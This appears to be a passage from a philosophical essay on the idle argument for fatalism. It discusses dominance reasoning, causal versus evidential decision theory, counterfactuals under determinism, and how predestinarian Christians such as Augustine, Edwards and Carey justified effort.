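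Even so, lines 1 to 3 are true in this case. Suppose you know you will die. If you take shelter, the bomb must be large, and you get −101. If you stay at home, the bomb could be large or small, but you get −100 either way, so staying is better by 1 point. Suppose instead you know you will survive. If you take shelter, you get 99, whether there is a small bomb or none. If you stay at home, there can't be a bomb, and you get 100, so staying is again better by 1 point.

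The fatalist compares dying in the shelter with dying at home, and surviving in the shelter with surviving at home, but does not compare surviving in the shelter, worth 99, with dying at home, worth −100. Those are your two options if the bomb is small, and the 199-point difference between them far outweighs the one point you gain by staying at home in each of the other two cases.

You can also see the mistake by working out how likely you are to die. If you stay at home, the probability is two thirds, because either bomb will kill you. If you take shelter, it is one third. So staying is worth ⅔ × −100 + ⅓ × 100, and sheltering is worth ⅓ × −101 + ⅔ × 99, which gives the same two totals as before. The fatalist's reasoning would be correct only if the probability of dying were the same for both acts, because then staying would come out 1 point ahead whatever that probability was.

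Going to the shelter would be worthwhile even if it protected you much less than this. Living is worth 200 points more than dying, and going to the shelter subtracts 1 point, so going is better as long as it lowers your chance of dying by more than half a percentage point.

None of this requires the future to be open. A determinist may think that earlier causes have already determined which bomb will fall, if any. The one-third probabilities in the calculation reflect what you know, and you still don't know which outcome has been determined. Even if a small bomb is certain to fall, you will live if you go to the shelter and die if you don't.

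Bledin attributes the failure to how "better off" works. Whether an act is better for you depends on the information you use to assess it. In line 1 you assess staying at home with the added information that you will die, and in line 2 with the added information that you will survive. In line 4 you assess it with only the information you actually have, which includes neither.

He gives another example to show that the same mistake can occur when nobody is choosing anything and the event is already over. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be the one. If Rose lost a cat, it is probably orange, so the two colours are not equally likely. If Pearl lost a cat, it is probably grey, so again the two colours are not equally likely. But it would be wrong to conclude that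 the colours are not equally likely overall, because three of the six cats are orange and three are grey.

Reasoning by cases works for many conclusions. Suppose Rose or Pearl lost a cat. If a fireman is on the way in either case, then a fireman is on the way. Bledin works out which conclusions can be drawn this way, and finds that comparisons of how good two acts are cannot. The idle argument looks sound partly because it has the same grammatical form as the fireman argument.

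### When dominance reasoning is safe

Dominance reasoning means choosing an act because it is better in every possible state of the world, and it is often an excellent way to decide. Suppose a shop sells two identical umbrellas at different prices. You are better off with the cheaper one whether or not it rains this week, so you should buy it, and you don't need to check the forecast.

This works because the weather doesn't depend on which umbrella you buy. Nate Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, writes the condition as Pr(s | a) = Pr(s) for every state s and every act a. The probability of each state has to stay the same whichever act you assume you will do. The chance of rain meets this condition, but the chance of dying in the air raid does not, because it is two thirds if you stay and one third if you take shelter.

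The fatalist could instead use the bombs as the states. Your choice doesn't affect which bomb falls, so the condition holds, but staying at home is no longer better in every state. It is 1 point better if there is a large bomb or none and 199 points worse if there is a small one. So the fatalist can't have both states that don't depend on the act and an act that is better in every state. If small bombs did not exist, staying at home would be better in both remaining states, and the fatalist would be right about that raid.

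The bad kind of dominance reasoning would rule out almost everything people do to prevent harm. Charlow mentions military spending and protection money, which earlier decision theorists used as examples. A shopkeeper might reason that he is better off not having paid the gang, whether or not it smashes his windows. He pays because paying makes it less likely that the gang will smash them. By the same reasoning, a government should not prepare for a pandemic, since it will have more money left if it doesn't, whether or not a pandemic comes. Much of the work of improving the world requires a sacrifice now to make a bad outcome less likely, so this is the form of the idle argument most likely to mislead people who do that work.

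Cantwell (2006), in *The Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, shows that the role of independence between states and acts depends on the kind of conditional. If the premises are ordinary "if … will" statements, a dominance argument needs independence as an additional assumption. If they are about what would happen, the argument needs no such assumption once its premises are true, but independence matters when someone argues for those premises. This helps to reconcile Bledin with Chrysippus, who rejected the premises that Bledin grants. Suppose a small bomb falls and you survive in the shelter. Then it is false that you would have been better off at home, so line 2 of Bledin's argument fails on the "would" reading. On the reading Bledin prefers, line 2 is true and the mistake comes later.

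Philosophers still disagree about what kind of independence matters. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has already filled two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Whatever the predictor did, you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the second. Causal decision theorists would therefore take both, since your choice cannot affect what is in them. Evidential decision theorists would take only the second, because your choice is strong evidence of what it contains, and people who choose that way usually get $1,000,000.

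The disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory doesn't help the fatalist. Going to the shelter helps cause your survival and is evidence that you will survive, so dominance reasoning about whether you will live or die is invalid under both theories.

### Charlow and Bledin on modus ponens

The idle argument seems to use modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". Modus ponens is about as secure as any rule of reasoning. If you are better off staying at home whether or not you will die, and you either will die or won't, it seems to follow that you are better off staying at home.

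The abstract of an early draft, Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reads in full, "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking." Charlow presents the problem with an example from 2013, when he concluded that he should stop smoking. He would rather smoke and stay healthy than give up and stay healthy, and if he was going to get cancer anyway, he would rather have smoked. But he greatly preferred giving up and staying healthy to smoking and getting cancer. He could accept that if he got cancer it was better to smoke, and that if he didn't get cancer it was better to smoke. He could therefore accept that if he got cancer or he didn't, it was better to smoke. Since one or the other was certain, modus ponens seemed to imply that it was better to smoke.

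Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) had already questioned the rule in *Ifs and Oughts*, proposing a theory on which modus ponens is invalid, although most everyday uses of it remain acceptable. In their example, ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are in shaft A, it is best to block a shaft, and the same is true if they are in shaft B. But rescuers who don't know where the miners are should block neither.

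The rescuers' choice has no effect on where the miners are, so the independence condition holds. But dominance reasoning also needs a single act that is best in every case, as choosing the cheaper umbrella is. No such act exists here, because "blocking a shaft" means blocking A in one case and B in the other.

Bledin still defends modus ponens, and in the journal version of his paper (Bledin 2020) he calls the rule unrestrictedly valid for "whether or not" statements. He treats the phrase "whether or not you will die" in line 3 as the question "will you die or not?", though it looks like the trivial statement that you either will die or won't. To apply modus ponens you would need that question as a premise, and on his theory your information supports a question only when it settles the answer. Unless you already know whether you will die, your information doesn't settle it, so the fatalist's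 argument isn't a case of modus ponens. If you do know, it may well be right to stay at home, but Bledin remarks that this would hardly lead young people into a life of idleness.

Charlow finds it strange that someone must have an answer to a question before they can reason from the question, since raising a question adds no information. He also objects that Bledin's theory gives up too many good arguments. Charlow's argument for smoking would be good if smoking had no effect on cancer, and the argument for the cheaper umbrella is good. Saying that "better" statements generally resist this kind of reasoning does not explain why they sometimes allow it.

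When the states are independent of the act, Bledin can still get the right answer by calculating expected values, because an act that is better in every such state always has the higher expected value. He lacks a rule of logic that covers these cases. That is a reasonable complaint if you want a logic of decisions, but it doesn't weaken his answer to the fatalist.

Charlow proposes restricting the situations that the logic covers. He calls a way of setting out a decision reasonable only if its states are independent of its acts. Modus ponens and dominance reasoning both hold within reasonable decisions. His table of smoking and cancer is not reasonable, so on his theory nothing follows from it, even though every line before the conclusion sounds true when read off the table. He puts the restriction more bluntly in an earlier draft, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, where he says that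 people can rightly find the premises of a modus ponens argument acceptable in a context and its conclusion unacceptable, if "acceptable" means only that a statement fits the way they have set out the decision.

He defends the restriction by comparing it with the common assumption that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Real people's probabilities often don't, but philosophers leave those people out of their models because anyone with such probabilities would be committed to accepting bets that are certain to lose money. Similarly, reasoning from the smoking table commits a person to smoking when he can see that he shouldn't.

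This dispute is about logic, and neither side supports the fatalist. Bledin holds that what you should do depends on the information you have, and that going to the shelter is better given that information. Charlow thinks a table whose columns are "die" and "survive" is the wrong place to start, because your choice helps determine which column you end up in.

Charlow thinks the original air-raid argument is weaker than his smoking puzzle because its premises are easier to reject. The fatalist says that if you survive, your precautions were pointless. But someone who goes to the shelter and survives will normally think there was some chance that it saved her, and she went in order to reduce her risk. Even if she learns in the morning that no bomb fell near her house, she has missed only the rest of her supper, and it would have been foolish to risk her life on that outcome.

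## How an act can make a difference when everything is determined

Someone can agree that the idle argument fails and still object that nobody in a determined world makes a difference to anything. The case for going to the shelter compared two outcomes if a small bomb falls: you will live if you go and die if you stay. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature only ever allowed one of these. If they allowed only your going, your death at home was never possible, and the comparison sets a real event beside an imaginary one. The objector can accept that shelters protect people and that doctors cure them, but thinks that making a difference requires two possible futures, and a determined world has only one.

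### Changing the future and affecting it

The complaint that determinism stops us from changing the future is weaker than it sounds. In his online notes on fatalism, Gabriel Uzquiano defines changing the future as making it the case that something that will happen won't, or that something that won't happen will. Nobody can do this, whether or not determinism is true. Suppose a woman's choice between tea and coffee is pure chance, and she has coffee. Then she was going to have coffee, and she did not replace a future that contained tea. Even if there is no fact yet about what she will drink, as some philosophers think, she can't change the future, because there is nothing for her to change.

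Affecting the future only means playing a causal role in how it unfolds. Uzquiano applies the same distinction between affecting and changing events to time travel. A traveller who visits London in 1666 cannot stop the Great Fire from having happened, but she might turn out to have started it. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past, then asks how people should make decisions.

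An invented example shows why affecting the future can be enough. A district has 10,000 young children, and measles is spreading towards it. Earlier causes determine that the district's health officer will run a vaccination campaign, and 10 children die. Without the campaign, 30 would have died. The officer did not change the future, since 30 deaths were never going to happen. She still averted 20 deaths, because averting them only requires that 20 more children would have died without the campaign.

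Her deputy might object that only 10 children were ever going to die. He is right, but only because the campaign was always going to take place. If he concludes that the district didn't need a campaign, he is repeating the idle argument.

The officer can have good evidence for the figure of 30. Suppose measles killed 3 in every 1,000 children in similar districts that had no campaign, and 1 in every 1,000 in districts that had one. She would collect the same evidence and draw the same conclusion even if the world contained a lot of chance.

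### What would have happened without the campaign

The person who made the original complaint may ask what makes it true that 30 children would have died without the campaign, if the district could never have gone without one. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals. On the theory that Stalnaker and the American philosopher David Lewis developed, the claim about the 30 children is true if they die in the possible world most like ours except that the officer cancels the campaign.

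It matters which similarities count. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells Frank Jackson's example of Fred, who teeters on the edge of a roof and then steps back. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Both remarks make sense, but the second onlooker reasons backwards from the jump to what would have led to it. Lewis argued that only the first kind of counterfactual shows what an act causes. Someone could also reason backwards about the campaign, arguing that the officer is conscientious and would have cancelled only if the measles had died out, so if she had cancelled, nobody would have died. That may be true of the officer, but it doesn't show what the vaccines did.

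So we should keep the past as it was and ask what would have followed if the officer had cancelled the campaign. Ideally, the comparison world would share our entire past up to the decision and obey our laws of nature. But if determinism is true, our past and our laws together imply that the officer runs the campaign, so no possible world meets both conditions and has the officer cancel it.

Lewis's solution was to allow a small breach of the laws. His comparison world matches ours until shortly before the decision, when something tiny happens that our laws forbid, such as a few neurons in the officer's brain failing to fire. Lewis called this a divergence miracle. As a result, the officer cancels the campaign. Everything after the miracle follows our laws, so measles spreads as usual and 30 children die.

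Cian Dorr, as McNamara explains, keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ instead. The atoms in his comparison world have always been in slightly different positions, although its large-scale history looks like ours. Daniel Nolan keeps both the past and the laws, and accepts that the comparison world is therefore impossible, since its history guarantees a campaign that the officer nevertheless cancels. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) develops this proposal and adds that the impossibility should be as confined as possible, so that everything after the cancellation unfolds normally. Philosophers have good reasons to argue about which account is right, but on all of them 30 children die if the officer cancels the campaign.

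On Lewis's view, the officer would not have needed the power to work miracles. Peter van Inwagen, a leading incompatibilist, had argued that if determinism is true, nobody could do otherwise without power over the past or the laws. Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), using the example of having just put his hand down on his desk. Even if earlier causes determined this, he argued, he was able to raise his hand, and if he had raised it, some law would have been broken. He did not claim to be able to break a law, because the miracle would have occurred just before he raised his hand, and raising it would not have caused the miracle.

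In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against van Inwagen on this point, but argues that, given his view of laws, Lewis could not rule out that we are able to perform miracles. She thinks this is a reason to reject that view, and that fixing the problem requires explaining abilities in terms of what someone would do under certain conditions.

These disputes are about what the officer was able to do. They don't affect how many deaths the campaign averted, because things without any abilities can make a difference. If a levee holds during a flood, and the town would have been under water without it, then the levee saved the town. Nobody denies this on the grounds that the levee had no alternatives to choose between. The officer may have had no real alternatives either, and this may matter to whether she deserves praise. But the campaign still prevented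 children's deaths, which was why she ran it.

There is a way to make sense of the comparison without deciding how the officer might have come to cancel. It is the interventionist account of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in *Causality* (2000) and the philosopher James Woodward in *Making Things Happen* (2003). To find out what an act does, you suppose that something from outside sets it one way or the other. This cuts the act off from its normal causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the district, let C be 1 if there is a campaign and 0 if there isn't, and let D be the number of deaths. The mechanism is

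D = 30 − 20C.

Setting C to 1 gives 10 deaths, and setting it to 0 gives 30. A randomised trial does something similar in practice, because patients get the drug based on a coin toss rather than their health or habits.

The equation is deterministic, and nothing about it suggests that C doesn't matter. Determinism even makes it simpler to compare what would result from different acts. Kment points out in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that if outcomes depend partly on chance, there may be several outcomes that an act might have had but none that it would have had.

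Pearl acknowledged that the interventionist account has a limit. If a model includes the entire universe, nothing is left outside to intervene on it, and the difference between causes and effects seems to vanish. A critic could object that determinism is a thesis about the entire universe, so this is the case that counts. But the officer's question is about measles in one district, and most of the world lies outside that district. Explaining what makes counterfactuals true of the universe as a whole still requires going back to Lewis, Dorr or Nolan.

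### How a deterministic chooser works

A chess program illustrates how something can choose among options when the result is already fixed. Suppose a program running on an ordinary computer is in check from a rook and has three legal moves. It can block the check with its bishop, move its king, or capture the rook with its queen.

1. The program lists the legal moves.
2. For each move, it works out the positions that could follow, including its opponent's best replies.
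3. It gives each move a score. The bishop move gets +0.5, the king move gets −1, and the queen capture, which would give up the queen for the rook, gets −4.
4. It plays the move with the highest score, the bishop move.

Given the same position and the same settings, the program will always play the bishop move. Someone who knew the code could have worked this out beforehand, and the queen capture was never going to happen. The program still has to evaluate the capture, because it avoids losing moves by evaluating them. If a programmer removed steps 2 and 3 because the move is determined anyway, and had the program play the first move on its list, its moves would still be determined, but it would lose most of its games.

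*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes human decisions in much the same way. A person considers what would happen given each available choice until she settles on one, and this determines what does happen. The paper adds that this also applies to games where the best strategy is to toss a coin, because a deterministic procedure can decide to toss it.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000) that fairly simple computer systems can represent the thought "I can, but I won't". When a chess program can capture a queen but won't, "can" means that the rules allow the capture and that the program would play it if it scored highest. The capture is an option in that sense, even though its score guarantees that the program will not choose it.

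In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a tournament between two chess programs on a deterministic computer, and asked whether a program that failed to castle in one game could have castled. If you replay exactly the same state, it will fail to castle every time. Dennett thought that to learn what the program is capable of, you should instead vary the position or its calculations slightly and see whether it castles then. Similarly, engineers can't find out whether a bridge could carry a heavier lorry by sending the same lorry over it again.

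In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher used a mechanical picture of choice to argue that acting need not be futile even if the outcome is fixed. An act is futile if doing it would bring you no closer to your goal than not doing it. Whether that is true depends on what would happen in each case, but the claim that the outcome is fixed concerns only what does happen. You can't infer from it that the act is futile, just as you can't learn from the final score of a chess game whether a different opening would have lost.

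This argument depends on the right kind of "if". Dummett's fatalist used a weak "if" that makes every conditional with a false first half true. A chess program that scored moves that way would be useless, because for every move it wasn't going to play, "if I play this, I win" and "if I play this, I lose" would both be true. A person or program making a choice needs to know what would follow from each option, whether or not they take it, given the rules of the game or the way measles spreads.

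A chess program compares possible moves without any beliefs about determinism. A person who accepts determinism does the same sort of calculation while believing that only one of her options is compatible with the past. Whether that belief makes her deliberation inconsistent is a separate question from whether her deliberation has effects.

### When effort really is wasted

Sometimes the fatalist is right about a particular outcome. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett called this "local fatalism". His example is a man who has thrown himself off the Golden Gate Bridge and wonders, on the way down, whether it was a good idea. He can still deliberate, but nothing he decides will stop him from hitting the water. A determinist doesn't have to believe that everyone is always in this position. The man himself wasn't in it a minute earlier, when whether he fell still depended on what he decided.

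To tell whether an effort is wasted in this way, you can ask what would happen to the outcome you care about under each of your options. If the outcome would be the same under all of them, local fatalism is true of it and the effort is wasted. The campaign isn't wasted, because 10 people would die with it and 30 without it. It would be wasted if the vaccines arrived after the measles outbreak had ended. Taking an antibiotic for a cold is also wasted, since antibiotics don't affect viruses.

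You can apply the test without knowing whether determinism is true. The man falling from the bridge would still be doomed if atoms sometimes swerved at random, and the vaccination campaign would still work if every atom followed fixed laws. But you need evidence about bridges or vaccines, and you can get the answer wrong.

You can also go wrong by describing the outcome too loosely. Some children in the district will die of measles with or without the campaign, so it is true that "children will die whatever we do". But that isn't a reason to do nothing, because the officer cares about how many die, and the campaign can change that. Much of the despair about poverty or disease seems to depend on this shift from "we can't end it" to "we can't affect it".

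A person can also cause a good result without making any difference to it. Kment describes two buttons, one on your desk and one on Mary's. If either of you presses today, the Department of World Improvement will improve the world tomorrow morning. Once one button has been pressed, the Department disconnects both. Your button disappears at 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers shortly afterwards whatever you do. If you press, you will cause the improvement. But the world will improve just as much if you don't, so Kment concludes that pressing is no better than not pressing if all you care about is whether the world improves.

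This is why an effort must make a difference to be justified, meaning that the outcome would have been worse without it. Affecting the future is not quite enough. It also matters that you are certain Mary will press her button. If you were only 90% sure, pressing your own would raise the chance of a better world from 90% to 100%, and you should press it.

### Betting on the past

So far the advice has been to keep the past fixed, imagine acting differently, and compare the results. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has described a bet for which this advice seems terrible.

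You must either raise your arm or keep it down, and you will win or lose money depending on a proposition, P. P is the proposition that the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that you will keep your arm down. You are certain that determinism is true, and that you can't affect the past or the laws. The payoffs, in Kment's presentation of the case, are:

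| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, the past did not determine that you would keep it down, so P is false and you lose $1. If you keep it down, the past did determine that you would, so P is true and you win $1. The two $10 results can't happen, so you should obviously keep it down.

But suppose we hold the past fixed when comparing the options. Raising your arm would then win you $10 instead of $1 if P is true, and lose you $1 instead of $10 if P is false. Either way, you would do $9 better by raising it, and you can't affect whether P is true. This dominance reasoning therefore favours raising your arm, even though you are certain to lose that bet.

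The fatalist in the air raid went wrong by comparing two states, dying and surviving, that his choice could affect. The bet doesn't involve that mistake, since nobody thinks that raising an arm affects what happened yesterday. Two theories of rational choice that give the same answer about the shelter therefore give different answers about the bet.

In evidential decision theory, you calculate the value of an act A by multiplying the value of each outcome O by Pr(O | A), the probability of O given that you do A, and adding up the results. Causal decision theory replaces Pr(O | A) with the probability that A would bring about O. In the most common version, this is the probability of the counterfactual "if I did A, O would happen". *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) instead uses Pearl's interventions, so it takes the probability of O after an intervention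 has set the act to A.

Evidential and causal decision theory rank the choices in Newcomb's problem differently. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that you take only the closed box, there is a 99% chance that it contains $1,000,000, so the evidential value of taking it alone is $990,000. The evidential value of taking both boxes is only $11,000 (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000). On causal decision theory, if q is the chance that the money is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

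In Ahmed's bet, let x be the probability you give to P before you choose. The causal value of raising your arm is 10x − (1 − x), or 11x − 1. The causal value of keeping it down is x − 10(1 − x), or 11x − 10. Raising it therefore has a causal value 9 higher, whatever x is. The evidential values are −1 for raising it and +1 for keeping it down, which are the amounts you would actually get. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014) concludes that causal decision theory "stands refuted".

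The bad advice comes from Lewis's miracles. Suppose that P is true and you keep your arm down. In the nearest world where you raise it, the past is the same until a small miracle lets your arm go up. P is still true there, because it is about yesterday and the actual laws, so you win $10. The advice to raise your arm is therefore based on winnings you could collect only if a miracle occurred.

### Replies to the betting puzzle

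Some causal decision theorists, including Howard Sobel and James Joyce, reply that you aren't facing a real decision in Ahmed's bet. Joyce argues more carefully that you can make genuine choices in a determined world, but not when you have to describe the situation using states that each allow only one act, as the bet requires.

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) object that some acts are better than others in such cases. They imagine a bet with two acts and three possible pasts. The first past leads the bettor to take the first act and win $200, the second leads the bettor to take the first act and lose $100, and the third leads the bettor to take the second act and win $100. Ian is nearly certain that the first past is the actual one, and Barbara is nearly certain that the second is. It seems clear that Ian should take the first act and Barbara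 the second, and it would be odd to tell them both that there is nothing to decide.

Their own proposal is called Selective Causal Decision Theory. Before calculating, you set aside any combination of act and state that you know would violate the laws. For each act, you then adjust your probabilities for the remaining states and calculate causal values as usual. In Ahmed's bet, this removes both $10 results. Raising your arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1, so you keep it down. They say it would be futile, or wishful, to raise your arm in the hope of a result that the laws exclude.

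Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure you have to be that an outcome is impossible before you ignore it. Suppose you are 99% certain that each $10 outcome would violate the laws. If you should ignore only what you are certain is impossible, you should still raise your arm. If 99% is enough, it is hard to explain why 98.99% isn't. They sketch several ways to settle this without committing to one.

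Kment's proposal makes the change gradual. He starts from the principle that when you deliberate, you have to accept the facts that your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. You should judge each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts. So if you are certain that they determine your act, you should use evidential decision theory, and if you are certain that they don't, you should use causal decision theory. If you are unsure, an act's value is a weighted average of its evidential value if you are determined and its causal value if you are not. The weights are the probabilities that you are and are not determined, given that the act is compatible with the facts you can't affect.

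This gets Ahmed's bet right. In Newcomb's problem, though, it implies that someone who is certain that the past determines her choice should take one box, and someone who is certain that it doesn't should take both, even if they agree about how reliable the predictor is. Many causal decision theorists will find that hard to accept, because their main reason for holding the theory was that it recommends taking both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Sandgren and Williamson can avoid the same problem. He had argued earlier that causal decision theorists have three options, all with drawbacks. They can assume against their evidence that nothing determines their present choice, stop insisting on two boxes in every case, or let impossible outcomes count and get Ahmed's bet wrong.

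In a related case from Williamson and Sandgren, a scientist is nearly certain that a deterministic theory, L, is true, and she has to end a paper by endorsing or denying it. She cares only about being right, so she should endorse it. But suppose that L is true and determines her to endorse it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied L, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and she would have been right. She would therefore do no worse by denying L, and causal decision theory seems to permit her to deny a theory she is nearly certain is true.

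They offer two repairs. One uses Nolan's impossible worlds, in which the laws stay the same when she acts differently. The other treats her endorsement of L as a claim about the actual world, rather than the world she would be in if she acted otherwise. On both repairs, the probability of being right by endorsing L equals the probability that L is true.

Dorr's view, on which the past would have been different instead of the laws, also gives the right answer in this case. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, thinks Dorr makes a strong case that the past of a determined world depends counterfactually on the present. But Williamson and Sandgren show that the problem returns if the scientist is writing about whether the universe was once in a certain state. If she can deny a well-supported claim about the past without doing any worse, because the past would then have been different,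 she again has no reason to follow her evidence.

McNamara thinks that causal decision theory is right but that its defenders have paid too little attention to how the meaning of counterfactuals shifts with context, as it did in the two remarks about Fred. Adam Elga also accepts causal decision theory but is more pessimistic. In *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), he argues that no theory of the usual kind can recommend both endorsing well-supported laws and taking two boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem tied to the same laws. No reply has won general agreement, and the puzzle is serious for anyone who wants a complete theory of rational choice.

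### Whether the puzzle affects ordinary attempts to do good

The puzzle doesn't affect the health officer. We can see why by setting out her decision in the same way as Ahmed's bet, with one column for pasts that determine that she runs the campaign and another for pasts that determine that she doesn't.

| | The past determines a campaign | The past determines no campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Run the campaign | 10 deaths | 10 deaths (impossible) |
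| Don't run it | 30 deaths (impossible) | 30 deaths |

If she counts all four results, as a standard causal decision theorist would, running the campaign saves 20 lives in both columns. If she sets aside the impossible ones, she compares 10 deaths with 30, and the campaign still saves 20 lives. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, and so does any weighted average of the two. The choice of theory mattered in Ahmed's bet because the money depended on what the past had determined about your own arm, whereas measles deaths depend on the virus, the vaccine and how many children are vaccinated.

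Sandgren and Williamson make a similar point about everyday choices. A determinist thinks that some of her options would break the laws of nature, but she doesn't usually know which, so she should take all of them seriously. She has reason to ignore an outcome only if she knows it would break those laws. Someone deciding whether to give to charity doesn't know this, and nobody is paying her according to what the past determined her to do.

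Causal and evidential decision theory could still lead to different choices in ordinary charity, for a reason unrelated to determinism. Districts that run campaigns may tend to have better hospitals, in which case part of the gap between 10 deaths and 30 is due to the hospitals. An officer who attributed the whole gap to her campaign would overestimate its benefit. But she can find out how good her hospitals are, and once she knows, her decision to run the campaign gives her no further evidence about them. She can then compare her district with others whose hospitals are equally good.

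## Working for an outcome believed to be certain

The health officer runs her campaign because she thinks more children would die without it. Others have worked just as hard for results they thought nothing could prevent. Christians who believed God had already chosen whom to save still preached and corrected one another, and Marxists who believed socialism was inevitable still organised strikes and went to prison for it. Critics of both groups asked why they bothered.

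### Rebuke, preaching and grace

Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, taught that people obey God's commandments only with the help of God's grace, and that God decides who receives it. He later recalled hearing that someone at a monastery in Adrumetum, in what is now Tunisia, had concluded that people should not rebuke a person for breaking the commandments, but only pray that he would keep them. In *On Rebuke and Grace* (426 or 427), Augustine argued that the monks still had to rebuke each other.

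Augustine's main reason is that grace can work through rebuke. Rebuke causes a useful pain, which may send the wrongdoer to "the Physician", meaning God. If God has chosen to bring this person back, Augustine says, God is doing him good even through the rebuke. In Chrysippus's terms, the return is co-fated with the rebuke, so the fact that the return is already settled is no reason to leave out the rebuke.

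Augustine also argues that because nobody can tell who is predestined to be saved, people should apply severe rebuke to everyone, like a medicine, to keep them from perishing or ruining others. A doctor who can't tell which patients will respond to a cheap drug may sensibly give it to all of them. But on Augustine's own view, no rebuke will save someone God has not chosen, so rebuking that person is useless except to protect the people around him. Augustine gives another reason that doesn't depend on results. He cites the prophet Ezekiel, who was told that a sinner will die for his own sin but that God will still hold the watchman responsible for failing to warn him.

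Jonathan Edwards, a Calvinist minister in colonial Massachusetts, set out the argument about means carefully in *Freedom of the Will* (1754). His opponents, the Arminians, held that the will determines itself, and objected that if everything is necessary, people try to become good in vain. Edwards replied that an effort is in vain only if the result doesn't follow, or if it follows but owes nothing to the effort. Necessity implies neither. If God has set up a fixed connection between effort and virtue, the effort brings the virtue about.

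Edwards then turned the complaint against the Arminians. He argued that if the will determines itself independently of anything that comes before it, then nothing anyone does beforehand, including teaching and prayer, can make a good choice more likely, so on the Arminian view these efforts are in vain. This goes too far, because an Arminian can say that a good upbringing is useful because it makes good choices more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee them. Edwards has a better point about the person who decides to take no trouble because everything is already settled. This person wants an easy life and expects to get one by doing nothing, so he still assumes that what he gets depends on what he does.

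William Carey, a shoemaker who had become a Baptist pastor in Leicester, faced the same objection about saving other people when he wanted English Baptists to send missionaries abroad. According to *The Missions Manifesto*, an introduction to his work from the Christian History Institute, many Christians of the time thought that when God was pleased to convert the heathen, he would do it without consulting them. Carey replied in the title of his 1792 pamphlet, *An Enquiry into the Obligations of Christians, to Use Means*, where "means" are ways of converting non-Christians. He printed a passage on the title page in which St Paul asks how people can call on a God they don't believe in, believe in one they haven't heard of, hear without a preacher, or preach unless somebody sends them. Each step depends on the next, and sending missionaries requires a society with some money.

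In the rest of the pamphlet, Carey estimated the population and religion of each country and suggested that church members give a penny a week. He answered the usual worries about distance, danger and unfamiliar languages by pointing out that merchants put up with all of these for profit. He also argued that if God has promised that Christ's kingdom will spread, Christians ought to help bring that about. He sailed for India the following year.

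An opponent could accept the whole chain and still stay at home. If God has promised that people will hear, then God will see to it that somebody preaches, and it need not be Carey. Carey answered that Christ's command to go into all the world was still binding. Like Ezekiel's watchman, he would still have his duty even if somebody else was going to do the work. His argument about means showed only that missions needed missionaries, so he needed the command to explain why he should be one.

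### Good conduct as a sign

Carey thought that preaching helped to cause conversions, but the seventeenth-century Calvinists described by the sociologist Max Weber in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) thought that nothing they did could help to cause their own salvation. They believed that God had chosen whom to save before the world began. According to Weber, they lived strictly and worked hard anyway, because they regarded good conduct as a sign that God had chosen them. Ministers told anxious parishioners that they had a duty to consider themselves chosen, and recommended constant work in a worldly occupation as the best way to become confident of it. Weber thought that predestination logically led to fatalism, but that the need for proof of being chosen had the opposite effect in practice. Historians have disputed his account ever since, but the reasoning he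 described is interesting whether or not many Calvinists followed it.

A believer in predestination who chooses between a strict life and an easy one faces a choice with the structure of Newcomb's problem. Suppose she values salvation at 1,000 points and thinks a strict life would reduce her enjoyment by 10. She believes that 90% of people who live strictly are among the elect, compared with 10% of those who don't. On evidential decision theory, a strict life is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 10, or 890, and an easy life is worth 100. On causal decision theory, the easy life is better by 10 points, because God has already chosen whether to save her and she would enjoy the easy life more either way.

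Her conduct may be weaker evidence than these numbers imply. Suppose God gives the people he has chosen a love of goodness, which leads them to live strictly. If she can tell how much she loves goodness, she already has all the evidence that her conduct could give her, so even an evidential decision theorist would see no point in forcing herself to live strictly as a sign. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential decision theory, after an imagined case in which smokers can feel the inclination that makes them smoke. If she does love goodness, she still has a reason to live strictly that doesn't depend on what her conduct is a sign of.

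Living strictly could still cause one benefit, relief from fear. But it relieves her fear only if she believes the sign, and it's hard to believe a sign you know you are producing on purpose.

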